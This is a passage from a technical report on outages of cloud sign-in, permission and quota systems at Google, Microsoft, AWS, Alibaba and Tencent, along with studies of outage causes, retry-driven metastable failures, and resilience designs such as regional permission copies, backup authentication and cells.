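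According to Google Cloud (2021), the network control plane hit a hidden fault while re-evaluating these old operations. It then stopped processing other network changes, and those requests timed out. Changing one number had triggered a batch of work in a component that served every region. A quota that only refused new requests would not have triggered this work, but customers would have had to resubmit their rejected operations.

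Existing virtual machines kept their connections as long as nothing changed them. But Google's automation sometimes moves a running machine from one physical host to another, and a machine that moved during the outage could not get the network settings it needed. The control plane failure thus spread to machines that customers were already using. Engineers paused these moves worldwide. They also paused changes to network quotas until they had installed a permanent fix.

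Up to 50% of network control plane operations failed in Google's central US region, and up to 15% failed in most others. Error rates reached 98% for customers trying to create or change a global load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers. Traffic between existing machines was affected much less, with up to 3.5% of data packets lost between regions.

Restarting the stalled control plane ended the outage because the fault affected only updates. At startup, the control plane loaded its settings through a different process that did not trigger the fault.

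The new quota value was correct, so checking it would not have helped. Google planned to add health checks that would automatically restart a stuck control plane, and to automatically stop moving machines when many had network trouble. It was already dividing the global parts of the control plane by region so that a fault would affect fewer customers, and it promised to continue.

### March 2021: Microsoft's automation removes a key in use

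When someone signs in through Azure AD, the service issues a token and signs it with a secret key. Applications check the signature with the matching public key, which Azure AD publishes in a global list. Microsoft replaces the keys regularly, and an automated system removes keys that are no longer in use.

Turscak (2021), in *Notification*, relayed Microsoft's preliminary analysis of the outage that began on 15 March. Engineers had marked one key "retain" for longer than usual to support a complex migration between clouds. Because of a bug, the automation ignored the mark and removed the key. The public list of keys changed at 19:00 UTC. As applications fetched the new list, they stopped trusting tokens signed with the removed key, and users lost access to Teams, Exchange and other applications.

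Microsoft restored the list at 21:05, just over two hours after the faulty version became public. Applications keep local copies of the list and refresh them on different schedules, so some storage systems kept using the faulty version until Microsoft sent an update that forced them to fetch a new one. The last of them recovered at 09:25 the next morning, more than 12 hours after the list was restored. Local copies had probably also delayed the outage for some applications, which went on accepting the removed key until their next refresh.

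The "retain" mark was a safeguard, but it depended on the same automation that deleted the keys. A separate system could have blocked the deletion of any marked key. Microsoft could also have counted how many recent tokens each key had signed. The scale of the outage suggests that this count would have shown the deleted key was in heavy use.

By March 2021, Microsoft's new rollout protections covered adding keys but not removing them. Microsoft did not explain why it covered additions first. That order makes sense for security, because an attacker who managed to add a key could forge tokens. But removal is the greater risk to availability, because it can lock users out and an extra key cannot. Microsoft added temporary safeguards for removal until the wider protections were ready.

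### May 2021: an incomplete list becomes a mass deletion

Google's own programs also need permission to use one another. Engineers use a central system to edit the groups that hold these permissions, and the system then writes the resulting access lists to Google's data centres as signed files. On 20 May 2021, some of those lists lost many of their members.

*Google's incident report*, reproduced in *Issue with multiple Google Cloud infrastructure components* (2021), attributes the outage to a hidden concurrency fault (an error in how simultaneous processes interact) and a missing safety check. The system wrote an incomplete snapshot of the group memberships, and software in some data centres treated the missing memberships as removals. For example, if a group contains programs A, B, C and D and the snapshot ends after B, a simple comparison shows that C and D are missing, but not whether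 an engineer removed them or the snapshot was cut short. The software deleted access files, which left some programs unable to reach the systems they needed.

Google had a safety check for this situation, but an update had accidentally disabled it for the older version of the software in some data centres. In June 2018, an unrelated change had similarly switched off the validation of Google's search configuration.

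Engineers looked for the cause by comparing the data centres. The affected ones used the older software, while the unaffected ones had the latest settings for the safety check. If every data centre received the incomplete snapshot, the working check probably prevented the same damage at the unaffected sites, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Even in the affected data centres, another part of the system had a working check that rejected the faulty lists. But the older software deleted the access files directly, so this check could not protect them. Each way a program can delete permissions needs its own check, or all of them need to go through a shared one.

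The effects varied widely by product and region. In Google's London region, error rates reached 95% for Cloud Storage and 100% for AI Platform, while only 0.63% of query jobs failed in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Across many regions, 69% of attempts to create a Cloud SQL database failed, but existing databases had no significant connection problems.

Automatic alerts reached engineers 30 minutes after the outage began. The engineers identified the incomplete snapshot 12 minutes later, at 06:07 Pacific time, and started shutting down the copying software worldwide at 06:21. This prevented further deletions but did not restore the lost permissions. Engineers began restoring the most important ones by hand at 07:44 and finished the whole repair at 16:10.

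The December outage ended within six minutes of the global repair because the quota cut had left the account data intact. Restoring deleted permissions takes longer. If each data centre had kept its previous access lists as a last known good version, engineers might have been able to restore them in one step, then reapply the few genuine changes made since.

### Plausibility checks and their weaknesses

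A plausibility check compares a proposed change with what engineers would normally expect, and holds it back if it looks wrong. The simplest version limits the size of a change. A quota program might block any change that cuts a limit by more than half, and an access system might block any change that removes more than 1% of a group's members at once.

A customer's complaint on a Google Cloud forum, *Multiple service quotas suddenly and drastically reduced*, gives useful figures, but the cause of the cuts is unclear.

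| Quota | Before | After | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state disk storage | 80 terabytes | 250 gigabytes | 521 gigabytes |
| Network endpoint groups | 2,500 | 100 | 93 |
| Certain Cloud Build requests per minute | 900 | 60 | Not given |

A rule against cutting a quota by more than half would have stopped all three cuts. A rule against setting a quota below current use would have stopped the first but allowed the second, which left the customer room for only seven more groups.

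Size limits are weaker against an error that persists. Suppose a program may cut a quota by at most 10% a day. After *n* days of false readings, the quota is 0.9ⁿ of its original size. A service that uses 60% of its original quota runs short on the fifth day. After 44 days, the shortest possible gap between Google's October change and its December outage, less than 1% of the quota remains. The limit still helps because the service runs only slightly short at first, which gives engineers time to react before the shortage becomes severe.

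A percentage limit can also miss a small but important change, such as the removal of one signing key. Some large changes are legitimate, so engineers need a way to override the limit. A company that closes a division may remove thousands of accounts in a day, and one that discovers a break-in may need to revoke access even faster. If ordinary work often triggers the limit, engineers may start to override it out of habit, as some of Google's engineers did with failing canary results.

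Checks for zero and missing values address the ambiguity behind the December and May outages. A usage report can have a separate value for "no measurement", so a program reads 0 only when a collector measured 0. A membership file can state how many entries it should contain, which lets the receiving program recognise a file that was cut short. A digital signature would not reveal a list that was already incomplete when the system signed it, because it shows only who signed the file and whether anyone altered it later.

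These checks fail when the false data looks normal. If half of a service's collectors stop reporting and the program adds up the rest, usage appears to fall by half, as it might in a real decline. Comparing the number of entries with an expected number doesn't help either if the system calculates the expected number from the incomplete list.

A stricter rule for permissions is to delete a membership only when there is a record that someone removed it, never because it is missing from a file. An incomplete snapshot would then remove no one's access, and a dismissed employee would still lose access quickly because an administrator's explicit removal would not be delayed. If a removal record were lost, however, the old permission would stay in force, so the operator would still need to compare the lists regularly and investigate any differences.

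Another approach is to check whether anyone still uses a permission before deleting it. This might have helped in Google's outage of 9 December 2020, five days before its sign-in failure. According to Google Cloud (2020), a change to access lists removed permissions that the network control plane still needed in one zone of the London region. The change passed its tests because engineers had rebuilt the test and canary environments with newer procedures, which left them without those permissions. The network ran on its existing settings for several minutes before the zone lost its connection to the rest of Google's network. About 60% of the zone's virtual machines were unreachable from outside for 1 hour and 24 minutes.

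Usage records could have shown that the permissions were in use, though they are less reliable for rarely needed permissions, such as those for an annual accounting job or an emergency account. The December case also shows why deletions should be staged even after they pass every test. The rollout system detected the errors and stopped automatically, so the change reached no other zone. Staging only works this way if the pause between zones is longer than the time a deletion takes to cause visible harm, which was several minutes here.

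All these safeguards work only if the check runs, and later outages show that Google and Microsoft had not fully solved this problem. Google Cloud reported that in May 2025 a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag that controlled how virtual machines' states reached other components. Safety checks should have forced a gradual rollout but did not start, and customers in two US regions had trouble creating machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes. In February 2026 Microsoft deployed an automatic repair region by region, but a data synchronisation problem made it act in all regions within a short time.

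After May 2021, Google promised stronger safety checks and better tests of how its access software handles errors. Tests before release cannot show that a check is switched on in every data centre. Engineers could verify this by regularly sending each data centre an incomplete list for a test group that no real program uses, and confirming that the data centre refuses it.

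## What studies of many outages found

The outages of 2018 to 2021 show several ways a policy service can fail, but they are too few to show which faults are common. Four studies looked for patterns in larger sets of failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined failures in five open-source data systems that many internet services are built on. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used public reports about 32 services, including Gmail, Facebook and Amazon's cloud. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) used Google's internal reviews of network failures, and *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) used Microsoft's internal records of severe Azure incidents in 2018.

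| Study | Cases | How the researchers classified them |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 198 failures, sampled at random from severe bug reports made since 2010 | Two people investigated each failure separately, then agreed on a result; the team reproduced 73 |
| Gunawi and colleagues | 597 outages from 2009 to 2015, in 1,247 news stories and company reports | At least four authors reviewed each outage and recorded only causes that a report stated |
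| Govindan and colleagues | 103 failures over two years | They grouped the causes that Google's engineers had confirmed into 19 categories |
| Liu and colleagues | 112 incidents over six months, all due to software bugs | By type of bug |

### How often a change comes first

In nearly 70 of the 103 Google network failures that Govindan and colleagues studied, engineers were carrying out a management operation, such as an upgrade or a configuration change, on the part of the network that failed. The researchers caution that the operation was not always the cause, and that their figures should not be used to calculate the risk of an operation, because Google wrote a review only the first time each kind of failure occurred. Google has since attributed at least 58% of its data-centre network outages from 2018 onwards to management operations. Both figures are consistent with the company's wider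 count, in which new programs and new configuration triggered about two-thirds of outages.

One of the network failures involved Google's Bandwidth Enforcer, a central quota system that limits how much traffic each service may send over the company's long-distance networks. While engineers were moving a group of links between routers, the records of the network's layout and its routes briefly did not match. A bug then made some addresses appear to belong to more than one cluster of servers, which the Enforcer's designers had assumed was impossible. The Enforcer treated a working long-distance network as failed and shifted traffic for several metropolitan areas onto another, which became overloaded and dropped data. As in Google's sign-in outage of December 2020, an automatic system took drastic action based on false data.

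Gunawi and colleagues also found upgrades to be the most common known cause. The 16% they reported for upgrades is 54 of the 340 causes they recorded, and one outage can have several causes. They found no stated cause for 355 of the 597 outages, so the 54 upgrade cases are 22% of the outages with a known cause and 9% of all outages. The 34 cases linked to configuration problems are 10% of recorded causes, 14% of outages with a known cause and 6% of all outages.

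The choice of categories affects the results even more. In the talk *Cloud Outages, Fast and Slow*, Gupta (2025) cited an estimate that human error leads to 85% of data-centre outages. Gunawi and colleagues put the share at 4%, but they counted human error only if a report mentioned it. If a company blamed an outage on "a configuration problem", they classed it under configuration, even if an engineer had typed the wrong value. A researcher who traces each fault to the person who wrote the code or approved the change can reach a very high figure from the same outages.

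Studies that use internal records require less of this guesswork. Software bugs caused about 40% of Azure's most severe incidents, more than any other cause. Some were data-format bugs, in which one component cannot interpret what another sends it. Google's June 2018 outage was this kind of problem, because an authorization server would not accept a new field. Mytton's blog post on cloud outages quotes two of the smaller shares from the Azure study, 13% for timing bugs and 7% for constants that engineers had set to the wrong value.

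The Azure data are from 2018, and cloud platforms have since added new kinds of services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses data from Microsoft's incident system to examine the services that host GPT models. These services can go down because of the same faults as ordinary cloud services, but they also have new problems, such as a drop in the quality of a model's answers. Older percentages may therefore not reflect the mix of causes today.

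### Mistakes in the code that handles errors

Programmers expect parts of large systems to fail, so they write error-handling code for events such as a full disk or a server that does not reply. Of the 198 failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that most or all users lost normal access. In 92% of those 48, a program detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the less serious failures.

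In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was simple. The code ignored the error, shut down a whole cluster over a minor problem, or contained only a programmer's note to finish it later. In the Hadoop file system, for example, storage servers register with a central directory. The programmers wanted a server to shut down if its software version was wrong, but the rule they wrote covered any error, so a brief fault in the directory shut down every storage server. A policy service can do similar damage if the programs that call it stop whenever they get an unexpected reply.

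In another 23% of the catastrophic failures, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the mistake. Three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of all the failures, so engineers would not have needed a copy of a worldwide system. Yuan and colleagues also built a tool that searches programs for the simplest mistakes and ran it on nine widely used systems. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the problems it found.

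Configuration changes played a part in 23% of the failures. Only about 30% of those changes were mistakes, and most of the others correctly turned on rarely used features. Checking that new settings were valid would not have prevented the failures that involved correct changes, or Google's March 2020 outage, which began with a valid bulk update.

The 92% figure is based on 44 of 48 cases, so sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from about 80% to 97%. Bug reports also leave out errors that programs handled correctly, because nobody noticed them. The figure therefore shows that bad error handling is usually present when a fault-tolerant system fails completely, but not how often error handling goes wrong.

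### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some outages continue after engineers have fixed the original fault. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, called these metastable failures. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, briefly overloads a system. The overload creates extra work, which keeps the system overloaded after the trigger is gone. Bronson and colleagues argue that this feedback loop is the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems, health care and operations research already knew of similar problems.

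Caches show why operators accept the risk. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache in front of it answers 90% of all requests, so that together they can handle 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. It can't answer requests before they expire, so the cache stays empty. A company could avoid this by never accepting more than 300 requests a second, but it would lose the extra capacity the cache provides. The same trade-off applies to Google's IAM, which relies heavily on caches.

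In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports and added one from inside Twitter. The public cases include four each from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and lasted from about ten minutes to more than three days. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered around 45% of them, and bursts of traffic around 35%. Retries kept more than half going. In over 55%, engineers had to reduce the load by slowing or dropping requests.

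Google's IAM outage of 8 April 2020 is one of the 21 because retries prolonged it. Huang and colleagues give its length as 3.2 hours, although IAM's internal requests failed for only 54 minutes. Many of the reports lacked detail, so the researchers used their judgement and marked some cases as only plausible.

Their experiments are stronger evidence that the loop works as described. In one, a client sent a steady stream of requests to a three-server database. The client waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds.

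| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Normal load (requests a second) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the client was soon sending about 20,000 requests a second, and the database completed only about 600. The database was still failing when the run ended after 500 seconds. A difference of one second or two percentage points separated a short slowdown from a lasting outage. An engineer who tests a system with a slightly milder fault could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

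The loop can also involve memory use rather than more requests. At Twitter, a load test made requests queue up in a core service, and the queue filled the service's memory. The service spent more time clearing out unused data, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue. Engineers cut the load to more than 20% below an earlier, healthy level. The success rate eventually stopped falling but stayed below target until they restarted the service.

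Misunderstanding the loop can also lead engineers to make it worse. Storage servers for Amazon's SimpleDB database had to confirm regularly with a central locking service that they were still part of the system. In June 2014, the locking service became overloaded, and the servers' retries added to its load. After several attempts, the servers gave up and stopped serving data. Amazon's engineers later decided that the servers should keep retrying, which would stop them from shutting down too early but also removed the limit on the extra load. About a year later, Amazon's DynamoDB had a similar failure, in which storage servers kept requesting membership data and overloaded the system that supplied it.

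### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a policy service can process 100 requests a second and receives 80 new ones. A client that gets no answer within one second tries again, up to two more times. If the service stalls for five seconds, 960 requests build up: 400 new ones, 320 first retries and 240 second retries. When the service resumes, it has almost ten seconds of work waiting. By the time it reaches a request, the client has stopped waiting, so the work is wasted and the client tries again.

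Every request now fails, and clients send each one three times. The service receives 3 × 80 = 240 requests a second and can process only 100, so the queue grows by 140 a second. The original stall is over, but the overload will not end by itself. Without retries, the queue would have held 400 requests. The service would have received 80 requests a second and processed 100, so it would have cleared the queue in 20 seconds.

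To recover without other changes, the service has to receive fewer than 100 requests a second, including retries. If *F* is the number of new requests a second, *C* the capacity and *r* the number of retries, this means:

*F* × (1 + *r*) < *C*, or *F* < *C* / (1 + *r*)

| Retries allowed | Requests a second when all fail (80 new) | New requests must fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 50 |
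| 2 | 240 | 33 |
| 4 | 400 | 20 |

With two retries, engineers must turn away well over half of the normal traffic before the service recovers, although it handled all of it before the stall. They could instead raise the capacity above 240 requests a second or stop clients from retrying. Huang and colleagues derive a more general form of this threshold, which also covers systems that slow down under load. They call a system vulnerable if its normal load is above the threshold. This service is vulnerable at 80 requests a second even when every measurement looks healthy.

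Retries can multiply when one service calls another. If an application, a storage service and a policy client each make up to three attempts, one user action can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the policy service. Central policy services are especially exposed to this because many other services call them.

The failure also depends on the service spending time on expired requests. If it could discard them almost instantly, it would answer 100 current requests a second, more than the 80 new ones it receives, so the backlog would shrink.

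### What delays between retries change

Engineers commonly program clients to wait longer before each retry and to choose the exact delay at random. Randomness matters most when many machines act together. Suppose 1,000 servers restart at once and each must send one request to the policy service, which still receives 80 other requests a second. If all the servers send their requests in the same second, the service receives 1,080. A fixed delay of 60 seconds only moves the burst to a minute later. Random delays of up to 100 seconds add about ten requests a second, for a total of 90, which the service can handle. Such a surge slowed Service Control's recovery in Google's us-central1 region in June 2025, and Azure's managed-identity service was overloaded in 2026.

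Longer delays also slow the growth of a retry storm. In the earlier example, suppose each client waits a random time of up to 60 seconds before its first retry and up to 120 seconds before its second. If every request fails, the load grows as follows.

| Time since the failure began | Requests a second, immediate retries | Requests a second, random and growing delays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 240 | 92 |
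| 15 seconds | 240 | 100 |
| 1 minute | 240 | 177 |
| Just over 3 minutes | 240 | 240 |

If clients delay their retries, and engineers repair the fault and clear the queue after ten seconds, the service receives 92 requests a second, which it can handle. If clients retry immediately, it receives 240 and becomes overloaded again. But after about three minutes, the delays no longer reduce the load, because clients still send every request three times, only later.

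Delays therefore help most in short faults, but the outages of 2018 to 2021 lasted from 47 minutes to more than 14 hours. For long outages, clients need a limit on the total number of retries. If each client limits its retries to 10% of its new requests, the policy service receives at most 88 requests a second, however long the fault lasts. However, more requests fail during a brief fault, because the limit blocks some retries that would have succeeded.

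In 2021, Bronson and colleagues considered it an open problem to build systems that withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing theory, simulation and small imitation services to predict when a service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model for predicting whether a system can get stuck at all. Isaacs and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simple example. A policy service with thousands of different callers would be much harder to model, partly because its operator may not know how each caller retries.

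### Why there is no reliable failure rate

Between June 2018 and May 2021, Google reported at least five broad outages that involved its sign-in, permission or quota systems: one in 2018, three in 2020 and one in 2021. That is about 1.7 a year, which is a rough minimum because it counts only published reports. Even if the list were complete and the outages independent, five cases would be compatible with a long-term rate between 0.6 and 4 a year. The period also begins and ends with an outage, which makes the rate look higher than it would over a period chosen in advance.

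Researchers studying larger collections of outages have rarely counted policy services separately. Gunawi and colleagues put unspecified failures of login and quota-checking servers in a general "server" category, together with failures of search and caching servers. They classified other sign-in outages under upgrades, load or configuration. To produce an estimate for policy services, someone would have to read and reclassify the original reports, most of which do not give a cause.

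Companies also choose what to publish. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) found that providers commonly say little or nothing about their failures and sometimes do not admit them. Mytton noted that Amazon's cloud had no easily accessible history of its outages. A high count can therefore be a sign of openness. In Gunawi and colleagues' collection, one social network averaged 23 outages a year, far more than any other service, mainly because the company announced so many itself.

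In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, a summary of the Azure research, Colyer (2019) calculated that Azure had about 280 high-severity incidents of all kinds in six months. Gunawi and colleagues found public reports of fewer than three outages per service per year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since Azure consists of many services and some of its incidents did not affect outside customers. But the difference is large enough to suggest that public reports cover only a small part of the incidents that engineers treat as serious.

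Cloud services have no standard reliability evaluation. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a public collection of availability data, contrasts them with cars, whose reliability US government agencies evaluate. In 2019, Uptime Institute reported that some people in the industry wanted mandatory outage reporting, but it thought this unlikely.

Mandatory reports would still leave out most near misses. If a canary catches a faulty quota record, or an engineer notices a false usage figure before a grace period ends, the company has no outage to report. Google's internal network reviews include a few failures that had no effect because engineers found a hidden fault in time. Without such cases, researchers can study how safeguards fail but cannot calculate how often they work. They would also need to know how many policy changes each company makes, because five outages in a thousand changes would call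 for very different repairs than five in a billion.

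## 2021 to 2024: designs that survive a lost policy service, and the Alibaba and Tencent outages

Nobody can predict how often a policy service will fail, so cloud companies try to keep other systems working without one. AWS keeps a copy of its permission records in every region. Microsoft runs a second sign-in system and divides its customers among isolated groups of servers. The regional copies and the second sign-in system rely on information from before the failure, so their safety depends partly on how old that information can get.

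### AWS: regional copies that keep deciding

AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* defines static stability as a system's ability to keep working normally, without needing changes, while a dependency is unavailable. AWS built IAM, its permission system, to have this property. Each region allows or denies requests using its own copy of the records that administrators edit in northern Virginia, and AWS spreads that copy across at least three separate sites.

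According to AWS, if a region loses contact with Virginia, a program with a long-term access key can keep authenticating indefinitely. A program that uses temporary credentials can get new ones from its region's Security Token Service (STS) for at least 24 hours. Rules an organisation has set for all its accounts also stay in force.

But an administrator may be unable to delete a stolen key during the outage, and a change made just before it may not have reached every region. Since long-term keys never expire on their own, an outdated access decision can stay in effect until the outage ends.

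Customers therefore have to prepare for emergencies in advance. AWS's *Appendix A*, part of a 2022 guide to isolating faults, recommends creating an emergency administrator account with its password, keys and permissions already in place, and locking the credentials in a vault. Creating the account during the emergency would require the control plane that has failed. A company that allows its staff to use only two regions faces the same problem, because if both have trouble, it may be unable to lift the rule and move its work elsewhere.

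### The AWS outage of October 2025

An outage severely tested AWS's design late on 19 October 2025, when DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use, became unreachable in the northern Virginia region, us-east-1. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

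One program writes plans for these entries, and three independent copies of another program apply them. One copy, which was running unusually slowly, checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. Before it applied that plan, another copy installed a much newer one, which the slow copy then overwrote. The faster copy then deleted the old plan during a routine clean-up, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. None of the three copies could repair the resulting state, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

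The failure affected several identity functions, some of them far from Virginia.

| Function | Where it failed | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary credentials from STS | us-east-1 | 23:51 to 01:19, and 08:31 to 09:59 |
| Sign-in through Identity Center, AWS's service for company staff | Customers who had set it up in us-east-1 | 23:51 to 01:25 |
| Console sign-in with an account's root credential, or through a company's own sign-in system at AWS's general address | Regions outside us-east-1 | 23:51 to 01:25 |
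| Queries to Redshift, a data analysis service, with IAM user credentials | All regions | 23:47 to 01:20 |

Console sign-in for IAM users also failed more often until 01:25, though AWS did not specify in which regions. AWS added in a status notice, which Sayer quoted in Network World, that the problem also affected IAM updates. One would expect this from the design.

AWS reported no general failure of permission checks outside us-east-1. Programs in other regions that already had credentials could apparently keep using them, so the regional copies seem to have worked. The failures in those regions came from functions that still depended on us-east-1. A defect made Redshift call an IAM interface in us-east-1 to look up a user's groups, even when the query ran on another continent. Customers whose users had local Redshift accounts were not affected.

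AWS had warned customers about this kind of dependency three years earlier, but had missed one in its own product. Such dependencies are hard to notice in normal operation because the calls to Virginia succeed. Engineers could look for them by cutting a test region off from Virginia and running ordinary queries.

The regional copy helped less inside us-east-1. STS does not depend on the IAM control plane, but in that region it needed DynamoDB. A local copy of the records protects a region when the central writer fails, but not when the local systems that serve the copy fail.

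Expiring credentials prolonged the outage for some Redshift customers. When machines in a cluster could not refresh their credentials, Redshift's automation tried to replace them with new virtual machines. AWS could not start new machines at the time, so those clusters stayed unavailable. Engineers restored the last ones at 04:05 on 21 October, almost 26 hours after they had repaired DynamoDB's addresses. Short credential lifetimes reduce the damage from a stolen credential, but they also mean that healthy machines stop working sooner when the renewal service is down.

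### Microsoft: a second system for signing in

Microsoft's Azure AD, later renamed Entra ID, has a backup authentication service. Microsoft's *Backup authentication system* dates the service to 2021, although an early version had protected Outlook on the web and SharePoint since 2019. Abdo's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service* explains how it works.

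While the main service is healthy, the backup records each successful sign-in and keeps the record for up to three days. Each record applies to one combination of user, device, application and resource. If a sign-in request fails unexpectedly, the gateway sends it to the backup. The backup checks the token or cookie the user's device presents, looks for an exact match among its records and returns the same kind of response the main service would have. The backup runs on separate servers and network paths.

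In effect, the backup renews recent approvals. Abdo put such requests at 93% of the total, but this is a share of requests rather than people, and the people left out may have urgent needs. The backup does not help someone who signs in on a new laptop or a guest from another company. An employee who last used an application at 17:00 on Friday could still use it through the backup at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later. By 09:00 on Tuesday, after a long weekend, 88 hours would have passed and the record would have expired.

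Coverage also depends on how an application requests sign-in. Microsoft lists Gmail's mobile app as protected, but Slack, Zoom and Salesforce as unprotected. The backup also cannot help when applications reject the tokens, as they did in March 2021.

The backup uses old information more selectively than AWS's regional copies do. It rechecks the user's device and network address. If it cannot check a condition during the outage, such as whether the user still holds an administrator's role, it treats that condition as unchanged since the last access. It also uses the certificate revocation status from when it last saved the session. But security events override the saved approval, so if an administrator disables an account or revokes its access, even just before the outage, the backup blocks that user until the main service returns.

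Administrators can switch off the assumption about roles for individual policies if they find it too risky, but users under those policies may then be locked out during an outage. Customers can therefore choose whether each policy fails open or closed when the missing information matters. They have to choose before an outage, because they cannot switch the assumption back on in time during one.

Microsoft sends its backup sign-in service a portion of normal traffic at all times, because an idle backup may turn out to be broken when engineers need it. In 2025 Microsoft described an incident that would have reduced sign-in availability, and said its various protections had kept availability above 99.999% for the whole month. In April 2025 it began to count sign-ins that succeed through the backup as successes. Its published availability figures now reflect users' experience better, but outsiders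 will find it harder to tell from them how often the main service fails.

### Cells: fewer customers in each failure

By 2026 Microsoft had divided Entra's users among 117 isolated groups of servers, called cells, each handling at most 2% of traffic, according to Virtualization Review's *Resilient Identity Foundation* (2026), which relied on public information that may be slightly out of date. If one cell fails, its customers lose service, but everyone else's requests still use current records. The main advantage over the other two designs is that nobody has to accept an old decision.

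Cells reduce the number of customers that a failure affects at once, without making failure less likely for any one customer. If each cell were down for an hour a year at a different time, every customer would still lose an hour of service a year, but a hospital, its suppliers and its ambulance service would probably not all lose service at the same time.

AWS draws a similar boundary on a much larger scale. AWS's *Partitions* describes separate IAM systems for commercial, Chinese and US government regions. Credentials from one partition do not work in another, so a company that operates in two has to maintain two sets of users and permissions. This helps explain why AWS does not give every region its own IAM.

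Any component that all the cells share remains a common point of failure, as Microsoft's rollout system was in September 2020. On 29 October 2025, an outage of Azure Front Door, the network service that carries traffic to many Microsoft products, also disrupted Entra for several hours.

| Design | What still works | What stops | How old a decision may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's regional copies | Permission checks for existing users and programs | Changes to users and permissions, including revocations | As old as the outage |
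| Microsoft's backup sign-in | Renewed access for recent users of supported applications | New sign-ins, guests, new accounts and group changes | Three days |
| Cells | Everything in the healthy cells | Everything that depends on the failed cell | No older than usual |

### Alibaba Cloud, 12 November 2023

Alibaba Cloud customers lost access to its control console and management APIs in every region on the day after China's largest annual shopping festival. The outage began at 17:44 Beijing time and all services were back at 21:11, according to company times quoted in Silicon UK's *Alibaba Cloud Outage Takes Down Shopping, Communications Apps*.

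Ruohang Feng, a former Alibaba employee who urges companies to run their own servers, collected Alibaba's notices and analysed the outage before any official review was available. Feng reported in *What Can We Learn from Alibaba-Cloud's Global Outage?* that Alibaba blamed an underlying service component and ruled out its network and data-centre hardware. Alibaba also named the affected products, which included file storage, a table database, logging and messaging. Most virtual machines, conventional databases and networks kept running.

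Feng inferred from this pattern that authentication had failed. The affected products all rely on Alibaba's central permission system for each request, while the conventional databases, which have their own usernames and passwords, stayed up. The strongest evidence was that public files in the storage service, which need no authentication, remained available. A fault in the disks or the network would probably have affected public and private files alike. Feng also doubted that billing was the cause, because some customers bought servers during the outage.

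An incomplete allow-list in the service that checks access keys would explain these refusals. Customers' programs sign their requests with an access key. Suppose the service checks that the key is valid using a list that another program generates. If that program fails to read some of the source data but finishes anyway, the list is correctly formatted but lacks some valid keys. The service then refuses those keys, because it can't distinguish them from keys that were never issued. If every region receives the same list, the same customers are refused everywhere. This explanation is a reconstruction that goes beyond the notices Alibaba issued during the outage.

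The reconstruction closely resembles Google's May 2021 outage, which also began with an incomplete list. The reconstruction would explain why customers could not avoid the failure by moving their work to another region.

Virtual machines kept running, but some businesses that used them were disrupted. Many programs could run without any change to their servers but had to fetch private files. Feng lists chat images that would not load on the shopping site Taobao, couriers who could not upload proof of delivery, parking gates that stayed shut and supermarkets that could not take payments. Product photographs on Taobao still appeared where a content delivery network had saved copies.

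Yicai Global's *Alibaba-Owned Apps Go Back Online After Technical Issue at Alibaba Cloud* reported that engineers restored service by restarting components in batches. According to Feng, Hangzhou and Beijing recovered in about an hour and other places in about three. Restarting in batches reduces the risk of a restart surge, but the last customers wait much longer.

### Tencent Cloud, 8 April 2024

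Five months later, Tencent Cloud had an 87-minute outage that affected 17 regions, according to TechNode's *Tencent Cloud says recent service failure results from cloud API anomalies* (2024). The fault was in the shared layer that handles API requests from customers and Tencent's own services. This layer performs many of the functions of a policy service. Tencent Cloud's *Cluster Pod TencentCloud API Ban* describes it as handling authentication and limiting each caller's request rate, across more than 400 products and tens of billions of calls a day.

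Tencent published a review on 14 April, and Feng relays its explanation in *What Can We Learn from Tencent Cloud's Major Outage?* Engineers were upgrading the API service to a version that exchanged data in a different format. Once installed, the new back end mishandled data from the old front end and generated faulty configuration data. Tencent did not release configuration data gradually enough, and the faulty data quickly reached every region.

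| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15:23 | Engineers detected the fault and began recovery |
| 15:47 | They found that returning to the old version had not fully restored service |
| 15:57 | They identified the faulty configuration data |
| 16:02 | They began to repair the data in all regions |
| 16:05 | Every region except Shanghai had recovered |
| 16:25 | They found a circular dependency in Shanghai and decided to send its traffic elsewhere |
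| 16:45 | Shanghai recovered, and a surge of visitors to the console forced a ninefold increase in capacity |
| 16:50 | The number of requests returned to normal |

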